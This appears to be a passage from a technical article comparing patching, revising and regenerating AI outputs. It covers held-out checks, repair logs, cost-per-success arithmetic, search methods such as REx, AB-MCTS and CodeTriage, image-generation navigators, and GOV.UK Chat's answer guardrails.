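The last row comes from an experiment in which 153 people judged whether single pictures were real or edited. They correctly identified 71.6% of the real photographs, so they weren't much better than the detectors at spotting pasted edits.

More training helped localisers find edits in re-rendered pictures, but not reliably. The average score of another localiser, MMFusion, rose from 0.13 to 0.74 after training on re-rendered edits from several generators. Versions trained on one family of generators did much worse on other families, and versions trained only on edited objects tended to miss edits elsewhere.

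Ordinary processing can also erase evidence of an edit. When Mareen and colleagues enlarged pasted edits with an AI tool and shrank them back to their original size, CAT-Net's score fell from 0.87 to 0.07.

An image repair system that saves the original picture, the mask and the result can show which pixels changed without a forensic tool. That comparison doesn't show whether the repaired picture makes sense, because an object's old shadow may remain outside the mask.

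### Held-out checks and a record of each repair

A repaired output should undergo at least one check that was not used to produce or choose it. For example, a team with 100 tests might give the repair system 60, use 20 to choose among the candidates and keep 20 for a final check. If the output fails the final check and the team uses the failure to guide another repair, those 20 tests are no longer held out, and the next version needs new ones.

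The held-out check should also be able to catch different kinds of faults. Twenty more tests of date formats would not reveal the wrong conclusion in the vaccine summary. For a formal proof, the held-out check could include a second proof checker and a person who compares the formal statement with the intended theorem.

A record of each repair shows which earlier results still apply. An entry for the vaccine summary might look like this:

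| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version repaired | A hash of the old summary |
| Flag | The date checker found that "3 March" does not match the log |
| Method | Patch by a model that saw sentence two, the complaint and the log |
| Change | "3 March" became "8 March" |
| Rejected candidates | One, which added a cause that was not in the log |
| Parts that rely on the change | Sentence five |
| Checks on the new version | Dates pass, conclusion fails |
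| Decision | Not released, and sentence five flagged |

A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Any change to the file almost certainly produces a different code, so the hash shows which version a check examined. *LLM2Cert* includes a hash in its repair prompts, along with the locked theorem, the previous proof and Lean's error messages. The number of rejected candidates is also worth recording, because the more candidates a fallible evaluator judges, the more likely it is to accept a faulty one.

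After a patch, it is safest to rerun every automatic check on the whole output, as APOLLO does when it reassembles a proof. This usually takes no more compute than checking a regenerated output of the same length. Patching mainly saves effort in human review, where people can concentrate on the diff and the parts that rely on it.

Some automatic checks also take a lot of computing power. The mathematician who runs Xena ran out of memory when he tried to check Anthropic's 13 million lines on his own computer, and needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. After a small patch to a project of that size, software can reuse earlier results for most files that the patch doesn't affect, and recheck only the changed file and the files that depend on it.

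## How should a system choose between them?

A system should use the method expected to take the least compute per success, and reconsider after each failure, because a second repair is less likely to work than the first. Patching often takes the least compute as a first try if the system only needs to check the change. Some systems decide as they go whether to repair or restart. In tests on code, this beat fixed rules on the same budget, though often by only a few percentage points. The gains were larger for images.

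### Expected cost per success

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, a system needs 1/p attempts on average to get one success. It pays to generate and check each attempt, so:

expected cost per success = (generation cost + checking cost) / p

In this invented example, generating a patch takes 1 unit of work and regenerating the whole output takes 10. Checking the whole output takes 20 units, and checking only the change takes 5.

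| Method | Generation | Check | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, checking only the change | 1 | 5 | 0.4 | 15 |
| Patch, checking everything | 1 | 20 | 0.4 | 52.5 |
| Fresh attempt, checking everything | 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 60 |
| Second patch, checking everything | 1 | 20 | 0.2 | 105 |

Generating the patch takes a tenth as much computation as regenerating the whole output, but checking the whole output afterward removes most of that saving. Checking just the patched part is enough only if the change can't affect the rest of the output.

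The last row allows for the decline in success over repeated repairs. If the first patch fails and a second would work only 20% of the time, restarting is cheaper with a full check. With a small check, the second patch would cost 30 per success, half the 60 for a fresh attempt. A patch is worth trying if its success rate exceeds the cost of one try divided by 60, which is 35% with a full check and 10% with a small one.

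When every output needs a full check, the cheapest plan in this example is to try one patch and, if it fails, make fresh attempts until one succeeds. Its expected cost is 21 + 0.6 × 60 = 57, compared with 60 for starting with fresh attempts and 62.4 for trying two patches first. These totals are close enough that a small error in the estimated success rates could change their order.

### What the rule leaves out

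Attempts are rarely independent, because a system will fail some tasks however many times it tries. It should therefore estimate its success rates from tasks on which an attempt has already failed. Repeated repairs can be even less independent, because each one is anchored to the earlier output.

The rule also ignores the harm of a false pass. Suppose one in 20 patches that pass the small check leaves a fault elsewhere, and releasing a faulty output counts as a loss of 1,000. This adds an average of 50 to each accepted patch, for a total of 65. If the full check misses nothing, patching with the full check now has the lowest total, at 52.5.

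Waiting time can also matter, because a system can make several fresh attempts at once, while each repair in a series can start only after the previous one fails.

### Repair as a bandit problem

A system rarely knows its success rates in advance, so it has to estimate them as it works. In the 2024 paper *Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff*, Tang, Hu and colleagues treated this as a bandit problem, named after slot machines. A gambler must divide a limited number of plays between the machine that looks best so far (exploiting) and others that might be better (exploring).

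REx treats each program the model has written as a slot machine. Playing a machine means asking the model to revise that program after seeing a test it failed. One of the machines is an empty program, and revising it means writing a new program from scratch, so REx weighs a fresh attempt against every possible repair.

REx draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each program and revises the one with the highest number. The draws come from a beta distribution, whose average is:

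(1 + C × h) / (2 + C + N)

Here h is the share of tests the program passes, N is the number of failed revisions made from it, and C sets how much the test results count. (The paper prints 2C in the denominator, but the distribution it defines gives C.) For the empty program, the average is 1 / (2 + N), where N is the number of failed fresh attempts.

Tang and colleagues found that a C of 20 worked well across their harder tasks. At that setting, a program that passes 80% of its tests starts with an average of 0.77, which falls to 0.53 after ten failed revisions. A program that passes no tests starts at 0.05. The empty program, which represents starting again, has an average of 0.14 after five failed fresh attempts. REx would therefore usually revise the nearly correct program, and is more likely to start again than to revise the one that fails every test. Because the draws are random, any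 program can still be chosen.

Tang and colleagues compared REx with three simpler ways of dividing the same number of calls to GPT-4 and other models. On competition programming problems, REx needed about half as many calls to match the best earlier results. On a software verification task, it needed between a half and a fifth as many. It saved few or no calls on easier problems. When many calls were allowed, REx solved only modestly more problems than the alternatives. They expect progress on the hardest problems to come mainly from better models.

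### Whether to widen or deepen the search

*Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue et al., 2025) makes the same choice with a tree search called AB-MCTS. At each point in the tree, the search either follows an existing branch or creates a new one. A new branch from the root is a fresh attempt, and a new branch from a program is another revision of that program.

The search estimates the range of scores each option is likely to produce, draws a number from each range and takes the option with the highest draw. There is less evidence about a branch that doesn't exist yet, so its range is wider and its draw is sometimes very high. This keeps the search from using its whole budget on one early program.

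On competition programming problems, public tests guided the search and hidden tests determined whether the final program was correct. According to Neurohive's *TreeQuest Framework*, a summary of the work, AB-MCTS solved 40.6% of one set with 128 model calls, compared with 37.9% for fresh attempts. On a second set, the figures were 39.1% and 37.8%. AB-MCTS can use more computation for the same number of calls, because revision prompts are longer.

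The advantage disappeared in a mathematics test that gave each method the same number of output tokens per problem (Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki, 2026, *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs*). A reward model scored the answers, and the highest-scoring one counted. The table shows the share of hard problems from the MATH500 benchmark that Llama 3.1 8B solved. A single answer was correct 22.4% of the time.

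| Method | 10,000 tokens | 20,000 tokens | 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated revision | 24.9% | 24.6% | 24.1% |
| Fresh attempts | 39.3% | 43.8% | 45.0% |
| AB-MCTS | 31.1% | 32.3% | 34.3% |
| BG-MCTS | 39.3% | 46.5% | 44.3% |

Repeated revision barely improved on a single answer, and AB-MCTS did much worse than fresh attempts. One likely reason is that, when revising, the model had no test results showing what was wrong, only a prompt to think about the problem again. The model was also much smaller than those in the programming experiments, and small models gain less from seeing their failed attempts.

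BG-MCTS is Miyamoto and colleagues' own method, which takes the remaining budget into account. It branches from partly finished solutions, so it mostly backtracks. The score for creating a new branch is:

average score of existing branches + ρ × variance of their scores

ρ is the share of the token budget that remains. Early on, the search favours new branches where the existing ones disagree. When only a quarter of the budget is left, that disagreement counts a quarter as much as at the start, and another term increasingly favours nearly finished solutions. A new branch started near the end might run out of tokens before it reaches an answer.

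In the table, BG-MCTS tied with fresh attempts at the smallest budget, led at the middle one and fell slightly behind at the largest. On a harder set of 60 competition problems, it solved 10.6% with 30,000 tokens, compared with 5.6% for fresh attempts, a difference of about three problems. The results from Miyamoto and colleagues give some support for starting wide and finishing deep, but they also show that fresh attempts are hard to beat.

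### Choosing which repair to try

REx and AB-MCTS evaluate a program mainly by its test score, which doesn't show how hard the program will be to fix. In *Make Every Expansion Count*, Sharony, Greenberg and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, CodeTriage, to estimate that difficulty. For each failing program, a larger model diagnoses the failure and describes up to three possible edits in words. CodeTriage reads the test output, the diagnosis and each description, then predicts how many revisions it would take to reach a working program starting with that edit. The larger model writes out the revised program only after these predictions, using the most promising edit.

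CodeTriage ranks edits by averaging each one's chances of leading to a fix within one revision, within two, and so on up to the depth limit. Suppose two revisions remain. An edit with a 30% chance of a fix within one revision and a 40% chance within two scores 0.35, while an edit with chances of 10% and 50% scores 0.30. CodeTriage picks the first, even though the second is more likely to lead to a fix within two revisions.

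To train and test it, the researchers tried every proposed edit on tens of thousands of failing Python programs, to a depth of four revisions. The results show how quickly the compute needed for repair grows. The first two columns of figures below come from the revision trees built with Qwen3-Coder-30B, and the last is calculated from them.

| Depth | Programs first fixed at this depth | Revisions tried for each unfixed program | Revisions per additional fix |
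|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.4% | 3 | 11 |
| 2 | 18.9% | 9 | 35 |
| 3 | 14.7% | 27 | 99 |
| 4 | 11.5% | 81 | 275 |

The remaining 27.5% of programs were still broken after all 120 revisions. If a fresh attempt takes about as much compute as a revision, it needs a success rate of only slightly more than 1% to match this exhaustive search at depth three. The programs still broken are often attempts at hard problems, so fresh attempts at those problems would also succeed less often than average. The study didn't measure that success rate.

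Choosing edits well reduces the compute needed to fix a program. On programs that could be fixed within four revisions, CodeTriage needed an average of 11.5 revisions, compared with 14.6 for AB-MCTS and 16.5 for picking edits at random. It also used 12% fewer output tokens than REx, which used the fewest of the alternatives. Removing the descriptions of the edits raised CodeTriage's compute use by 22%, so much of the benefit came from reading a description of each edit before making it.

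CodeTriage's lead was smaller when Sharony and colleagues paired it with 11 other repair models and included programs that might be impossible to fix. With a limit of 16 revisions, it solved 84.8% of problems, compared with 83.8% for REx. Each search started from one failed draft, and none of the methods could make a fresh attempt. Adding that option, with its own predicted distance to a working program, would make it possible to test directly when to restart.

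A developer can also limit this kind of search to training. *From Search to Policy* reports that training on examples found this way raised first-attempt success by up to 4.4 percentage points over a standard training method, with no extra computation when the model is in use.

### Learning when to stop, refine or regenerate an image

The critic in Jaiswal and colleagues' image system chose among four actions by following a prompt. In *Generation Navigator*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model to make a similar choice. After each picture, a reviewer model gives the navigator a score and a written critique. The navigator then stops, refines the picture with an editing instruction, or regenerates it from a rewritten prompt. Regenerating is nearly a fresh attempt, except that the navigator has seen the failed picture.

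The researchers first checked whether the choice matters by both regenerating and refining each flawed picture and comparing the results. Regenerating won 47.0% of the time, refining won 39.4%, and the rest were ties. A system that always did one or the other would therefore often make the wrong choice.

The training reward combines the best score in a run, the score of the last picture, a small penalty for each extra turn and a term for correct formatting. A run that scores 4.8 out of 5 on its first picture gets a higher reward than one that scores 4.5 and then 4.8. A run of 3.0, 4.0 and 4.8 gets a higher reward than one of 3.0, 4.8 and 4.0, because the last turn of the second run made the picture worse. Improving both the best and the last score by 0.05 points is enough to offset the penalty for an extra turn.

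On T2I-ReasonBench, a test of prompts that require reasoning, each method could make up to three pictures:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One picture | 57.8% |
| Best of three pictures | 59.3% |
| One picture from a rewritten prompt | 68.9% |
| Best of three pictures from a rewritten prompt | 69.4% |
| Generation Navigator | 79.1% |

The fourth row is the proper baseline because it uses the same number of pictures, and the gain over it is almost ten percentage points. The comparison probably favours the baseline, because the benchmark's own evaluator chose the best of the three. The researchers also tried four other models as the reviewer, and accuracy stayed between 77% and 80%, which suggests that the navigator hadn't just overfitted to one reviewer.

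Counting pictures leaves out the time the navigator spends deciding. In a separate timing test, it reached 77.4% accuracy and took 52.5 seconds per prompt, mostly because it wrote out its reasoning. A version that skipped the reasoning took 21.7 seconds and reached 76.0%. On very simple prompts, an untrained navigator did worse than generating a single picture, presumably because it kept changing pictures that were already right. Training removed this problem. Liu and colleagues thus show that a system can learn when to leave an output alone.

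*Look Back to Move Forward* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also lets the system choose which picture to edit. An edit can break something that was right, and a system that always continues from the latest picture then uses its next turns to restore it. The paper's planner can instead edit any earlier picture or generate a new one. In a test with equal budgets and GPT-5.5 as the planner, a free choice of picture scored 5.0 points higher than always editing the latest and 2.8 points higher than always editing the highest-scoring one. The highest-scoring picture isn't always the best starting point, because its one remaining fault may be harder to fix by editing than two faults in another picture.

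### What a deployed system does

GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot for questions about public services, took a much simpler approach for its 2024 pilot. According to the team's decision record, *Output guardrails* (2024), testers who tried to provoke bad answers had exposed problems that the team didn't think it could fix by changing the prompt, so it decided to check each answer after the model had written it.

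The team considered a separate model call for each rule, a single call that covered all the rules, and a specially trained model. It chose a single call to GPT-4o, which had done well in tests and was faster and used fewer tokens than separate calls. If an answer fails, the system tells the user that the answer triggered a guardrail, but not which one. It doesn't patch, revise or retry the answer, so it doesn't have to handle failed repairs.

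Blocking flagged answers takes only one generation and one check per answer, but every false flag loses a sound answer. The team therefore planned to pay particular attention to false alarms. Suppose 2% of answers are faulty, and the check flags 95% of those and 3% of the sound ones. Out of 10,000 answers, it would block 190 faulty ones and 294 sound ones.

Regenerating once after each blocked answer would add less than 5% to the number of model calls. It could recover many of the sound answers that the check blocked by mistake, unless the same questions kept triggering the same false flags. But when the blocked answer was faulty, the second attempt could produce another faulty answer that the check misses.

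When the research system Generation Navigator runs out of turns, it delivers its highest-scoring picture, even if that picture is still faulty. BG-MCTS likewise returns its highest-scoring finished answer. Delivering the best attempt makes sense for a picture, because the user can often see what is wrong with it. It is riskier for advice about taxes or benefits, where the user may have no way to notice an error.
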